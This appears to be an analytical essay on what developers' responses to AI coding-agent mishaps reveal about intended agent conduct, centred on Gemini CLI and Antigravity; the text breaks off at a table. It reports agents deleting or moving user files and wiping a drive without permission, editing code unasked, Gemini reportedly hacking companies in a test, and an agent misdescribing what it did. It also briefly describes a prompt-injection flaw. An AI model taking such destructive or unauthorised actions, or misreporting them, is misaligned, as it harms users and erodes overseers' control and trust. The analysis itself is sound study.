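# What developers' responses to AI agent mishaps reveal about the conduct they intended

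## How a mishap can show a rule nobody wrote down

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or post on a website, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Companies began selling agents widely in 2025, mostly for writing software, and some soon deleted users' files, wiped a working database or posted abuse on a social network, which nobody had asked them to do. Their developers apologized, changed the product, blamed somebody or kept quiet. When a developer has never published detailed rules for its agent's conduct, its reaction is some of the little public evidence of what it wanted the agent to do.

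An AI agent consists of a model, the trained network that produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and tools. When a user asks the agent to rename a folder, the harness sends the model the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. The model replies with a command, which the harness runs either immediately or once the user approves it. The harness then returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. A developer that dislikes the outcome can retrain the model, reword the system prompt, or change the harness so that it no longer runs the command.

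The system prompt is the easiest of these parts for an outsider to read as a statement of what the developer wants, but few developers release it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine AI companies, found that only Anthropic and xAI released the prompts of their deployed models. Anthropic's published text leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools, which is a large omission for an agent.

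### Who has published rules

A published specification is a detailed public document on how a developer's models should behave, including what they should do when instructions conflict or don't cover a situation. The Future of Life Institute requires concrete guidelines with worked examples, and does not count mission statements, brief descriptions or internal training documents. Two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, meet that standard in December 2026.

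In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which it describes as a "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when the company regrouped the rules around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One rule, under the heading "Control and communicate side effects", bears directly on lost files because it deals with the unintended results of what a model does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI moved this rule from root level, where no user can override it, to user level, where a user explicitly can. He regrets the move, though he reports that an AI model he consulted thought it changes nothing in practice.

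OpenAI also admitted that its current models do not yet fully follow the new text, according to a Reuters report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). So even a detailed specification is evidence of what a company intends, but only a rough guide to what its models will do.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior", which the company uses to train its Claude models. It is 84 pages long and applies to the mainline, general-purpose models, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It may not cover special-purpose Claude models.

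The other companies whose agents matter here have published less, or something different:

- **Google.** Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for its Gemini models as of June 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. Google does publish long risk documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, monitoring and misuse, for instance in cyberattacks.
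- **xAI.** It too had no detailed specification in June 2026. It posts the system prompts of its Grok chatbot in a public repository, a practice it began after two incidents in 2025. The latest update the institute found there was from December 2025.
- **Amazon.** It submitted a transparency report on its Nova Premier model for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). No counterpart to the Model Spec is known.
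- **Replit and Cursor.** Both sell coding agents, and no specification is known from either. Both also use other companies' models, so a customer may be running a model whose maker has a published specification inside a harness whose maker has none.

Developers usually disclose little about the safety of their AI agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on a survey of 30 agents. Developers had published an agent-specific system card (a formal safety and evaluation document) for four of them, and had disclosed no internal safety results for 25.

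An unstated norm is a rule of conduct that a developer holds or enforces but has not set out in a published specification. Such a rule may still be written down internally. The clearest example comes from Anthropic. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic released the full constitution in January 2026. Until then, outsiders knew of those rules only through the leak, although the model had already been trained on them.

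Google and xAI may well have such papers too. Under Measure 7.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories must give regulators a report that specifies how they intend a model to operate. The specification has to cover the model's principles, how the model ranks competing instructions, what it should refuse, and the system prompt. Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. So when one of their agents misbehaves, the rule it broke could be written in a regulatory filing or an internal draft, or it could be known only to a few engineers.

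### Why a breach brings out a rule

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied a similar problem among people. Everyday life rests on expectations that everybody applies but hardly anybody can list. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024) quotes Garfinkel's observation that people asked about these expectations have "little or nothing to say". Garfinkel instead sent his students out to violate an expectation and note what happened, a method he described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) and now known as the breaching experiment.

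In the first of these, a woman told a member of her car pool, who was one of Garfinkel's students, that she had had a flat tire the day before. The student asked what she meant by a flat tire. She looked stunned for a moment, then replied with hostility that a flat tire was a flat tire and that the question was crazy. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters, all with much the same result. Probably none of their subjects could have stated beforehand the rule that friends must not demand definitions of plain words, yet all of them enforced it within seconds.

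Another exercise had students behave like lodgers in their own homes, for 15 minutes to an hour a day according to Scambler in *Sociological Theorists*. They were formal, cautious and very polite. Their families were bewildered and angry, and some called the students selfish or inconsiderate. Of the two exercises, this one is closer to software, because each act was harmless or even good manners. A parent writing house rules would never have thought to forbid any of these acts.

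An agent that wipes a database may be breaking an unwritten rule by accident, as the students did on purpose. Perhaps no engineer had thought to write "do not delete the customer's records to get rid of an error message". If the company is then visibly alarmed and works to prevent a repeat, that is some reason to think it had been relying on such a rule all along.

The comparison fails in several ways, most seriously because the respondents differ. The woman in the car pool replied at once to an acquaintance, with nothing at stake, while a company replies after hours or days, through lawyers and publicists, with customers, investors and perhaps a judge in mind. The company also made the agent, so when it condemns what the agent did, it is also defending itself. The students could also choose a single expectation to break, whereas a real mishap tends to break several together (the agent deleted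 data, did not ask, and then misreported what it had done). If the company apologizes for "the incident", readers can't tell which of these it minded.

Garfinkel's followers would also object to the word "rule". Crabtree and colleagues insist that rule-following cannot explain everyday order. On their view, an angry reply shows that something was out of order, but the observer adds the neatly worded rule with its scope and exceptions. The objection has some force for companies too. A company's alarm at a deleted database is good evidence that it expected something else, but much weaker evidence for any exact wording of that expectation.

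### What developers do afterwards

A developer response is whatever the developer says, changes or leaves alone after a mishap. Seven kinds recur, often several at a time.

| Response | Example | What it suggests, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | An executive calls a deletion unacceptable | The company wants the public to think it has a rule against the act |
| Instruction fix | A new line in the system prompt: ask before deleting | The company wants the model to act differently, in roughly the way the line describes |
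| Technical restriction | The agent loses access to the live database, or the harness backs up every change | The company wants to prevent or limit the harm |
| New test | Engineers add the failed task to the checks they run before a release | The company expects later models to get it right too |
| Compensation | A refund | The company accepts some responsibility, or values the customer's goodwill |
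| Blame placed on the user | A spokesperson points to the permissions the user had granted | The company thinks those permissions covered the act |
| Silence | No statement and no visible change | Very little |

An instruction fix is usually the best evidence of an unstated norm, because the developer had to put into words how the model should behave. A technical restriction, which makes an act impossible or reversible whatever the model decides, protects the customer better but is harder to interpret. A company that moves its live database out of an agent's reach may believe the model should have known better, may have concluded that no model can be relied on to know better, or may never have had a view about the model's judgment.

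When a company blames the user for a mishap, it implies a rule about what the agent had the authority to do. If it answers a complaint by noting that the customer had switched off the confirmation prompts, it commits itself to the position that an agent may delete things without asking when those prompts are off. The company might not say this if nobody were threatening to sue.

Silence is the hardest response to use as evidence of what a developer intended. In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test in May and hacked into three companies. Google confirmed this only after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, according to *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026). Its roughly four months of public silence does not show that it had no objection to its model breaking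 into companies.

A later study in Garfinkel's tradition shows how easily a real norm goes unspoken. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had assistants cut into waiting lines around New York. When one assistant cut in, people in the line objected 54% of the time. When two more of Milgram's assistants were already standing in the line and did not object, the figure fell to 5%, though people presumably still disapproved of cutting in.

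### Five questions to put to each case

Comparing cases as different as a lost folder and an abusive post requires asking the same things of each:

1. What had the developer written before the mishap?
2. What did the agent do?
3. What did the developer say?
4. What did it change?
5. Did the change last?

The first question depends on dates. OpenAI keeps dated versions of the Model Spec, and a public repository like xAI's records edits, so a reader can check what the text said on a given day. Readers can't do this with a help page that a company rewrites without notice. For the second question, logs and surviving files are much better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which is more text from the same model and may be wrong. The third and fourth questions are separate because changing a product is usually harder than making a statement.

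Here is an invented case in three lines:

A user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes a subfolder of meeting notes that has no backup. The developer apologizes and adds to the system prompt: "Ask before deleting any file you did not create."

If the old system prompt didn't mention deletion, the agent broke no written instruction, and any rule it broke was unstated. Without asking, it took a destructive action, one that deletes or overwrites data and may be impossible to undo. The apology shows that the developer considers the result bad, or at least bad publicity.

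The added line still lets the agent delete its own temporary files without asking, and anything else once the user agrees. So it best supports a rule about consent, such as "do not destroy other people's work without their permission", rather than a general rule against deletion. The same wording also fits a less flattering reading. The company may have always thought backups were the user's responsibility, and added the question so that it could point to the user's approval if files were lost again.

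Only the fifth question helps much in deciding which reading is right. If the line is still in the prompt six months later, even though users have complained about being asked too often, the rule about consent looks more like something the developer believes in. If the line is gone after three weeks, it matters whether anything replaced it, such as a block in the harness or a newer model that asks without being told. If nothing did, the apology is most of the evidence left.

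## Gemini CLI loses a user's files, July 2025

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that Google released on 25 June 2025. It runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and works directly on the user's computer. The next month, it lost the files of Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July. Gupta is not a programmer. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", meaning that he described the software he wanted and had an AI model write the code.

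Gupta was trying Gemini CLI out against Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent, and had started it in a separate folder of Claude experiments, so the stakes were fairly low. He asked for some housekeeping: the agent should rename the folder it was in to "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files into "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells what followed from Gupta's own write-up:

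1. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder while working inside it. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. By Gupta's account the command failed, and no folder appeared.
3. The agent carried on as if the folder existed and ran commands to move everything into it.
4. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop, could not find it, and asked the agent to undo the move.
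5. The agent searched for the files without success. It then wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically" and had lost his data.

Gupta's main complaint was that the agent never checked, between steps 2 and 3, whether the new folder was on the desktop. Programmers call this a read-after-write check, and here it would have taken one short command to list the desktop's contents.

### How three files could become one

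A failed `mkdir` destroys nothing by itself. Gupta blamed the loss on how the Windows `move` command handles a missing destination. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. Otherwise, it renames the file to the destination name, as tldr's *move*, a short reference page for the command, confirms.

Suppose the project folder holds three files, `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and the agent moves them one at a time to the folder it wrongly believes it has created. On Gupta's theory this happens:

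| Command | What Windows does | What still exists |
|---|---|---|
| Create "anuraag_xyz project" | Fails | All three files, no new folder |
| Move `a.txt` there | Renames it "anuraag_xyz project" | `b.txt`, `c.txt`, and a file with the folder's name that holds the text of `a.txt` |
| Move `b.txt` there | Gives it the same name, overwriting the text of `a.txt` | `c.txt`, and a file with the folder's name that holds the text of `b.txt` |
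| Move `c.txt` there | Gives it the same name, overwriting the text of `b.txt` | One file with the folder's name, holding the text of `c.txt` |

With a hundred files, 99 would be lost. If the folder had existed, the same commands would have put every file inside it, so nobody could tell from the commands alone which would happen.

Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and that AI had helped him analyze the failure and write it up. Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, examined his reconstruction in a thread that frontpage reproduces, and several thought it could not be right.

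A reader called clippyplz raised the most damaging objection. If each file had overwritten the one before, the last should have survived on the desktop as a file named "anuraag_xyz project", but the listing in Gupta's log showed no such file. After the first move, the agent found only subfolders left in the project folder and began moving those separately, so something had happened to the files, but clippyplz could not say where they had gone.

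Another reader, layer8, objected that the agent had used a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for every file at once, rather than moving the files one by one as in the table. layer8 wrote that Windows stops with an error when told to move several files onto a single name, in which case nothing should have been overwritten. A third reader said instead that a wildcard move creates the missing folder, which would also have saved the files.

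Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming, but a reader called magicalist could not find it there, and the page does not cover what happens when a target folder is missing. According to the page, `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script, a file of commands that Windows executes in order. Gupta's theory therefore holds only if the agent ran its commands that way, which layer8 thought possible. There is also some doubt about which command ran. AI Incident Database links to a log described as the "full powershell conversation", and in PowerShell, a newer Windows command line, `move` is another name for a different command, `Move-Item`. But the agent may have run its commands in a different shell from the one Gupta was typing in.

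A reader called gwynforthewyn wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the desktop lay outside the agent's sandbox, an environment that limits which files a program can reach. The agent did keep telling Gupta that it could see only the project folder. But the security company Tracebit, which examined the tool that summer, found that it ran without a sandbox by default. Unless Gupta had switched one on, something else must have stopped the command.

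The files disappeared, but the table describes only one way this could have happened, and probably not the exact one. The criticism of the agent depends less on what Windows did with the commands. The agent emptied a folder without looking where its contents were supposed to have gone, and it learned they were missing only when Gupta could not find them.

### What Google had told the agent to do

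Google has no detailed specification for Gemini, but Gemini CLI is open source, so anyone can read its system prompt. Simon Willison (simonw) posted the text when the tool was released, in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*. Gupta's session took place four weeks later, so his agent may have used a version that Google had since edited slightly.

Several of the agent's instructions look as though they should have protected him. The agent had to confirm with the user before taking "significant actions beyond the clear scope of the request". Before running any command that would change the file system, it had to explain the command's purpose and possible impact. It also had to read files rather than make assumptions about their contents.

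None of these rules fits the accident well. Gupta had asked for the files to be moved, so moving them was within the scope of his request. The rule about assumptions covers what is inside a file, but the agent was wrong about whether a folder existed. It could have followed the rule about explanations and still lost the files, because it would have honestly explained that the move put them in the new folder. Google had considered destructive commands when it wrote this part of the prompt. In one worked example, a user asks the model to delete a directory, and the model replies with the command it can run and a warning that the deletion is permanent. But move commands, unlike delete commands, don't usually look dangerous.

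Google also told the agent not to ask for permission itself, since the harness would show the user a confirmation box. This is sensible, because ordinary software can show the box every time, while a model might fail to ask. But a box with a command to move everything to "anuraag_xyz project" would have looked to Gupta like what he had requested. To refuse it, he would have had to know that the folder was missing and what Windows does in that case, and he had little chance of knowing either. The missing safeguard was a check on the result, which more requests for consent would not have provided.

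The prompt has no line that required such a check after creating a folder or moving files. It did require checks after other kinds of work:

- **After changing code,** the agent had to run the project's build, style and type checks, an instruction that Google marked "VERY IMPORTANT".
- **After writing a new application,** it had to review the work against the original request and make sure that the program compiled.
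- **After a commit,** which saves a set of changes in the version-control program Git, it had to run another command to confirm that the commit had succeeded. If a commit failed, the agent was not to work around the problem unless the user asked.

The rule for commits is almost exactly the one Gupta needed. If it had also covered folders, the agent would have listed the desktop's contents after running `mkdir`, found no new folder, and stopped.

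Other lines may have made a check less likely. Google told the agent to keep going until it had completely resolved the user's request, to aim for fewer than three lines of text in each reply, and to give no summary after a file operation unless asked. The agent could have run a check without breaking any of these instructions, since a check is a command, not text in a reply. But an agent trained and told to keep going and say little has less reason to pause over a step that normally works. If that step fails, a user who gets no summary is also less likely to notice.

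### Broken rule, missing rule or plain incompetence

The agent did not clearly break a written rule. The nearest candidate is an instruction to read files and "validate any assumptions" before planning a change. Google put it in a procedure for tasks like fixing bugs and adding features, though one could stretch it to cover assumptions about the state of a folder. The prompt also ends with a reminder that the agent's core function is "efficient and safe assistance". If that counts as a rule, the agent broke it, but any accident would break it, and the word "safe" does not specify what care Google expected here.

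A gap in the rules is more plausible. Google's engineers asked for checks on code, applications and commits, the work they expected a coding agent to do, and may not have anticipated a product manager using the agent to organize his folders. If so, they held an unstated norm, roughly "make sure that a step worked before you build on it", and wrote down only some of the cases it covered. The evidence for this norm is the prompt, which Google wrote before the mishap, so embarrassment over the mishap can't explain it.

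The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. The engineers may have chosen to require a check after a commit but not after `mkdir`, because creating a folder almost never fails and an agent that inspected the disk after every small step would be slower and cost more to run.

The remaining possibility is that the agent was incompetent and that rules had little to do with the loss. `mkdir` normally reports an error when it fails, and any programmer is expected to read it. This doesn't need to be a written rule, just as an employer doesn't need to tell an accountant that the sums must be correct. One Slashdot commenter asked how anybody could fail to verify that a directory exists after running `mkdir`. Another replied that human developers had made the same mistake for years, because scripts continue after a failed command unless they are written to stop.

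Comments in the Hacker News thread lend this reading some support. Several people described similar losses with Claude Code. One said it deleted a whole file when asked to remove a single function, and another reported the same after asking it to remove one test. These are anecdotes, and the errors differ from the one in Gupta's case, but they suggest that agents in mid-2025 were careless with files whatever their developers had put in the prompt.

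A fault in the harness would look much the same from outside. One reader in the thread had seen coding tools that didn't report failed terminal commands to the model. If that happened here, the model received no error message, and the fault lay in ordinary software. Checking the desktop again would still have revealed the failure, which is the usual argument for a read-after-write check.

The agent blamed its "gross incompetence" and guessed that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". In the thread *Another AI fail*, a reader called immutable found this explanation nonsensical. The agent claimed to have sent the files to an unknown location, although it could see the commands and each one named the destination.

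The agent probably broke no specific written rule. A gap in its instructions and the model's incompetence probably both contributed, since a more careful model would have checked without being told, and a line in the prompt might have made this one check. A new instruction to verify file operations would have suggested that Google saw a gap and wanted to close it, whereas an automatic backup would have been consistent with either explanation.

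### What Google said, and the patch that was for something else

Little is known about how Google reacted at the time. The news site Mashable asked the company for comment but had received no response by publication, according to the part of its report that Slashdot reproduces. Gupta also filed bug report 4586 in the tool's public GitHub repository, where Google's engineers would most naturally have answered him, but it is unclear whether any of them did.

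An unanswered press inquiry is even weaker evidence than a long silence, because it covers only the time between a reporter's message and the article's publication. Google may have thought the loss was serious but not had a response ready, or it may not comment on individual bug reports. The case also put little pressure on the company, because only one person had lost some experiments and many online commenters blamed him for having no backup.

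Google did respond that month to a different complaint about Gemini CLI, a flaw that let attackers steal data. *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, combines that flaw with the deleted files and says that Google issued urgent patches to address "these AI-induced harms". A reader who took the entry at face value would conclude that Google had treated the loss of a user's files as an emergency. An AI model wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the summary does not represent its official views.

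The dates that Tracebit published do not support this:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Google releases Gemini CLI |
| 27 June | Tracebit reports the security flaw, and Google gives it a first rating the same day |
| 21 July | Gupta loses his files |
| 23 July | Google raises the flaw's priority and severity |
| 25 July | Google releases version 0.1.14 with the fix |
| 28 July | Agreed date for making the flaw public |

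Google had known of the flaw for 24 days when Gupta lost his files, and it raised the flaw's rating two days later. Tracebit mentions no connection between his complaint and the new rating. By then several other people had independently found at least part of the flaw, which was reason enough for Google to take it more seriously.

Version 0.1.14 is no evidence of what Google thought about Gupta's loss, and the content of the fix shows this more clearly than the dates do. The flaw involved prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys text it was only supposed to read. An attacker could use it to run commands without the user's permission or knowledge, according to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*. No attacker was involved in Gupta's case, and the agent was doing a job he had given it. A patch that stops hidden commands would not have made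 the agent check for a missing folder.

The security case shows that Google could respond quickly to a complaint about this tool. Tracebit reported its finding through the company's channel for vulnerabilities, got a first assessment the same day, and later received comments on a draft of its article. Gupta's complaint was about reliability and went to a public bug tracker. The difference in response may reflect the two channels more than how much Google minded each kind of harm.

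In one of those comments, dated 25 July, Google came closest that month to stating publicly how it meant to protect users of Gemini CLI. It said its security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing", and that users who chose to work without a sandbox would see a permanent red warning. So Google relied on a technical restriction that users had to turn on themselves. The comment was about attackers, and Google never applied it to Gupta. Doing so would have come close to blaming him for his settings.

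Some readers made that argument on their own. In *Another AI fail*, a reader called aramova pointed out that the tool already had a sandbox and a way to revert changes, and that Gupta only had to enable them. The sandbox is a weak answer here because it mainly protects what is outside the project folder, and, as a reader on Hacker News noted, Gupta's files were inside that folder. The revert option would have been much more useful if it covered files moved by a command.

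Google had therefore at least considered that its agent might make changes a user would want to undo. It may have left the protection off by default because it regarded recovery as the user's responsibility or, just as plausibly, because the tool was a month old and the engineers did not yet trust the feature enough to turn it on for everyone.

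## What Google changed in its coding agents afterwards

Google kept working on Gemini CLI, and outsiders can read the edits and some of the engineers' discussion of them. The edit that best shows what conduct Google wanted came six months after Gupta lost his files. It was a pull request, a proposed code change that other contributors review before it becomes part of the product. NTaylorMullen (2026) opened this request, *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (number 17263), on 22 January and merged it on 7 February.

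### Inquiries and directives

The rewritten system prompt told the agent to distinguish inquiries, which ask for analysis or advice, from directives, which ask for action. NTaylorMullen said the purpose was "to prevent goal-creep and unintended modifications during research phases". Goal-creep is an agent's tendency to take on more than the user asked for.

If a user asks, "Why does the login page crash when the password is empty?", that is an inquiry, and the agent should read the code and explain the crash. "Fix the crash" is a directive. "The login page crashes when the password is empty" could be either. On 3 February NTaylorMullen added a default for such cases, under which the agent should assume an inquiry and act only on an explicit directive. In the same edit, NTaylorMullen instructed the agent to "stop and wait" after answering a question, and to be proactive only while carrying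 out a directive.

The June 2025 prompt instructed the agent to keep going until it completely resolved the request. An agent could reasonably have decided that resolving a question about a crash included fixing the crash. The new text rules that out, and it supports the norm that a question about a user's code does not give the agent permission to change the code.

### The tests for the new rule

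Some of the tests in the pull request compare the prompt with a saved copy, which only catches accidental changes to the wording. Others run a model and check its behavior. Gemini Code Assist, Google's automated code reviewer, described two of these in its summary of the first draft. One checks that the agent leaves files unchanged when a user asks it to inspect code for bugs, and the other checks that it edits them when asked to fix the bugs. Google needed both because an agent that never edited files would pass the first check but couldn't fix anything.

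A reviewer, gundermanc, then ran the behavioral tests on all the models. Because a model's behavior can vary between runs, each test had to pass three times out of three. The reviewer wrote that the new tests did not seem to meet this standard "for Gemini 3.0 at least", and that some older tests might have stopped meeting it too.

A model that left the files alone nine times in ten would pass all three runs only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a model that usually obeys could still fail. Also, gundermanc did not say which of the new tests had failed. The draft also tested when the agent should hand work to specialized helper agents, and those tests may have been the ones that failed.

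The default to inquiry and the instruction to stop and wait came after gundermanc's remark, and NTaylorMullen wrote that the instruction was meant "to stabilize workflows". So two of the strictest parts of the rule may have been fixes for unreliable test results rather than responses to user complaints. Nobody in the discussion reported a later run with the new tests passing three times out of three. The final description of the pull request mentions only the tests of the prompt's wording, so the behavioral tests may have changed or moved elsewhere before the merge.

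The harness checks which model is running and gives the new prompt only to the Gemini 3 family, while older models keep the old one. This was sensible engineering, since the rewrite seemed to have made some previously passing tests fail. But it left people using Gemini 2.5 without the new rule's protection, which suggests that Google didn't consider unrequested edits an emergency.

The rewrite still reached the public quickly. On 10 February, Google's *Preview release* (2026) listed "better system prompt rigor" among the improvements. A week later, according to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*, the company made Gemini 3 the default for all users, which should have given most of them the new prompt.

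### Whether earlier mishaps prompted the rewrite

NTaylorMullen did not name an incident in the pull request. Contributors use the related issues section to link the bug report that a change addresses, but NTaylorMullen wrote there only that the work was part of an "ongoing effort to improve agent reliability and engineering quality". A bot labelled the request as still needing a linked issue.

The label is routine. When aishaneeshah (2026) submitted a different change on 10 February, a bot closed it for the same omission, citing a new rule that every pull request must have an issue. NTaylorMullen, who wrote the rewrite, did name an issue for a smaller edit to the same prompt, *refactor(core): remove memory tool instructions from Gemini 3 prompt*. This suggests that the omission was not just neglected paperwork, and that the rewrite probably did not respond to any single complaint.

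The new prompt's content doesn't fit Gupta's case either. His request was a directive, so the agent would still have gone ahead. The new prompt does require the agent to validate its work before treating a task as finished, but the checks it lists are builds, tests and linting (an automatic search for errors and poor style), which all concern code. A model told to validate its work might also look for a missing folder, but Google still had not written that instruction into the prompt.

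Complaints about the Gemini 3 models themselves are a better match. *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, includes a user's homemade rules to stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from "Instantly editing/deleting/creating files on simple questions". This is a user's report, and it may concern another harness. If the user was working in Gemini CLI, the new prompt had not stopped this behavior, because Google added that model to the tool only on 27 February. A problem with the newer models would also explain why Google gave the rule only to them.

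The pull request is therefore strong evidence that Google's engineers wanted the agent to leave files alone when asked a question, but it gives little reason to think they wanted this because of an accident.

### Restrictions in the harness

Google was also changing what the harness would let the agent do, whatever the prompt told it. The main steps in Google's release notes that could affect a destructive action are these:

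| Date | Change | Does the user have to do anything? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | An experimental policy engine lets users and administrators set rules for the agent's use of tools | Yes, turn it on and write the rules |
| 14 January 2026 | The harness treats folders as untrusted by default | No |
| 3 February 2026 | A `/rewind` command goes back through the history of a session | Yes, run it |
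| 17 February 2026 | Plan mode lets the agent research a task before changing anything | Yes, enter the mode or ask for a plan |
| 5 May 2026 | The harness checks shell commands more strictly | No |
| 8 September 2026 | The harness restricts the agent when it cannot establish that a folder is trusted | No |

A saved checkpoint to return to after a bad command would have helped Gupta, and `/rewind` comes closest to providing one. Google describes it in the notes as a way to navigate the session's history, so it is unclear whether it restores files that a shell command moved or deleted.

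Plan mode is more informative about the norm. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, explain that the agent can read and search but cannot modify any file except its own plans. It can also use a new tool, `ask_user`, to ask what the user wants instead of guessing. The three Google employees present the mode as a way to research a change "without risk of eager code changes".

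This mode is close to the rule about inquiries, except that the harness enforces it instead of relying on the model to comply. Google released the two together in version 0.29.0. Google probably meant the rule seriously, since it wrote it into the prompt and also built a mode to enforce it. The restriction is easier to interpret than most because its developers explained what they were worried about.

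Plan mode is still optional. Google announced in March that it had enabled the mode by default, which made it available to everyone, but a session starts in plan mode only if the user changes a setting. Kipruto and colleagues also explain how to remove the mode altogether, and say that users who prefer to "live on the edge with Auto-Edit mode" can do so. Google seems to want an agent that does not edit without permission, and to be content for users to give that permission for all edits at once.

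The rule about inquiries seems to have lasted. Later changes dealt with other matters. NTaylorMullen removed instructions about the agent's memory tool, and in May Google steered the models towards small edits rather than wholesale rewrites. Google announced no reversal of the rule in its notes up to 15 September, though such notes seldom cover prompt wording.

### The deleted .git directory

The bug report *agent deletes user's .git*, issue 19729, looks at first like a test of whether the rewrite had fixed the problem. Its number suggests that it dates from later in February. The user kingarrrt had asked Gemini CLI to repair a broken submodule, a Git repository nested inside another. The agent renamed the submodule's `.git` directory, where Git keeps a project's history, to `.git.bak`. After repairing the submodule, it mistook the backup for one of its own temporary files and, by kingarrrt's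 account, deleted it without asking. This erased the user's local commit history, which was recovered only because the file system had made a snapshot.

The report can't show whether the rewrite worked, because kingarrrt was running version 0.23.0, which Google released on 7 January, before the rewrite. kingarrrt was also using a Gemini 2.5 model, and even an updated copy would have given that older model the old prompt.

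A newer model might have done the same, since the user's request for a repair was a directive. The agent lacked a rule about what it may delete during a task it has permission to do. kingarrrt asked Google for a "hard-coded, inviolable rule" against deleting backups of user data, and asked it to require confirmation before the agent deletes anything that it did not create as a temporary file.

That last phrase covers a case that a plain instruction to ask before deleting files the agent did not create might have missed. The agent had in a sense created `.git.bak`, but it did so by renaming the original directory, so the contents were the user's. If it had copied the directory instead, deleting the copy would have been harmless.

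The issue shows no answer from Google. It is still labelled as needing sorting, and nobody is assigned to it. kingarrrt doesn't say whether the harness's confirmation box was switched on, so the agent may have been using a permission the user had given earlier.

Google later protected `.git` directories in a related product, Antigravity CLI. Since 18 June 2026, individual users have been unable to use Gemini CLI with a Google account login, and Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs them to the Antigravity tools. Enterprise customers and holders of paid API keys can keep using Gemini CLI, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

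In version 1.0.9 of the new program, from about June, Google added `.git` to the sandbox's list of dangerous paths to prevent "unauthorized or destructive repository modifications". This technical restriction guards against roughly the harm that kingarrrt reported, but Google did not mention the report, and the rule may not cover a directory called `.git.bak`. The rule also applies only inside the sandbox, and Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows settings in which the sandbox is off.

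### Two erased drives in Antigravity

The original Antigravity, a desktop coding program that Google launched on 18 November 2025, also had an accident. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* dates it to 27 November. The user, a Greek photographer and graphic designer who calls himself Tassos M, was building a program to sort photographs by rating. While clearing the project's cache, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. This Windows command deletes everything on the D: drive, including subfolders (`/s`), without asking for confirmation (`/q`).

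Tassos told The Register (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025) that he could not recover the files, though he had backups of most of them. He had been using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. He accepted part of the blame and put the rest on Google for designing a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands".

A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company took such issues seriously and was "actively investigating what this developer encountered". Google neither called the deletion unacceptable nor defended itself by pointing to Turbo mode, so its statement is compatible with almost any view of what the agent should have done.

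The agent was much more forthcoming, and when the user asked whether it had been given permission, it replied that it absolutely had not. This reply is poor evidence of a norm at Google, because a model is likely to agree that it did wrong when an angry user confronts it about an empty drive.

By offering Turbo mode, Google accepted that users could authorize an agent to run commands without asking each time. Tassos had given that authorization, but wiping the drive was not part of the job, and his settings can't sensibly be read to mean that he wanted it.

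The defaults are better evidence, and they became more cautious over the following year. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that, shortly after the launch, the recommended settings let the system decide which commands needed a person's approval. Agentpedia's unofficial *Antigravity security guide* adds that the agent could reach files outside the project folder. Google's later tutorial, *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, tells new users to choose "Review-driven development", in which the agent asks before running commands. Access to outside files is now off by default, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity auto accept autopilot guide*.

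| Setting | At or soon after launch | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
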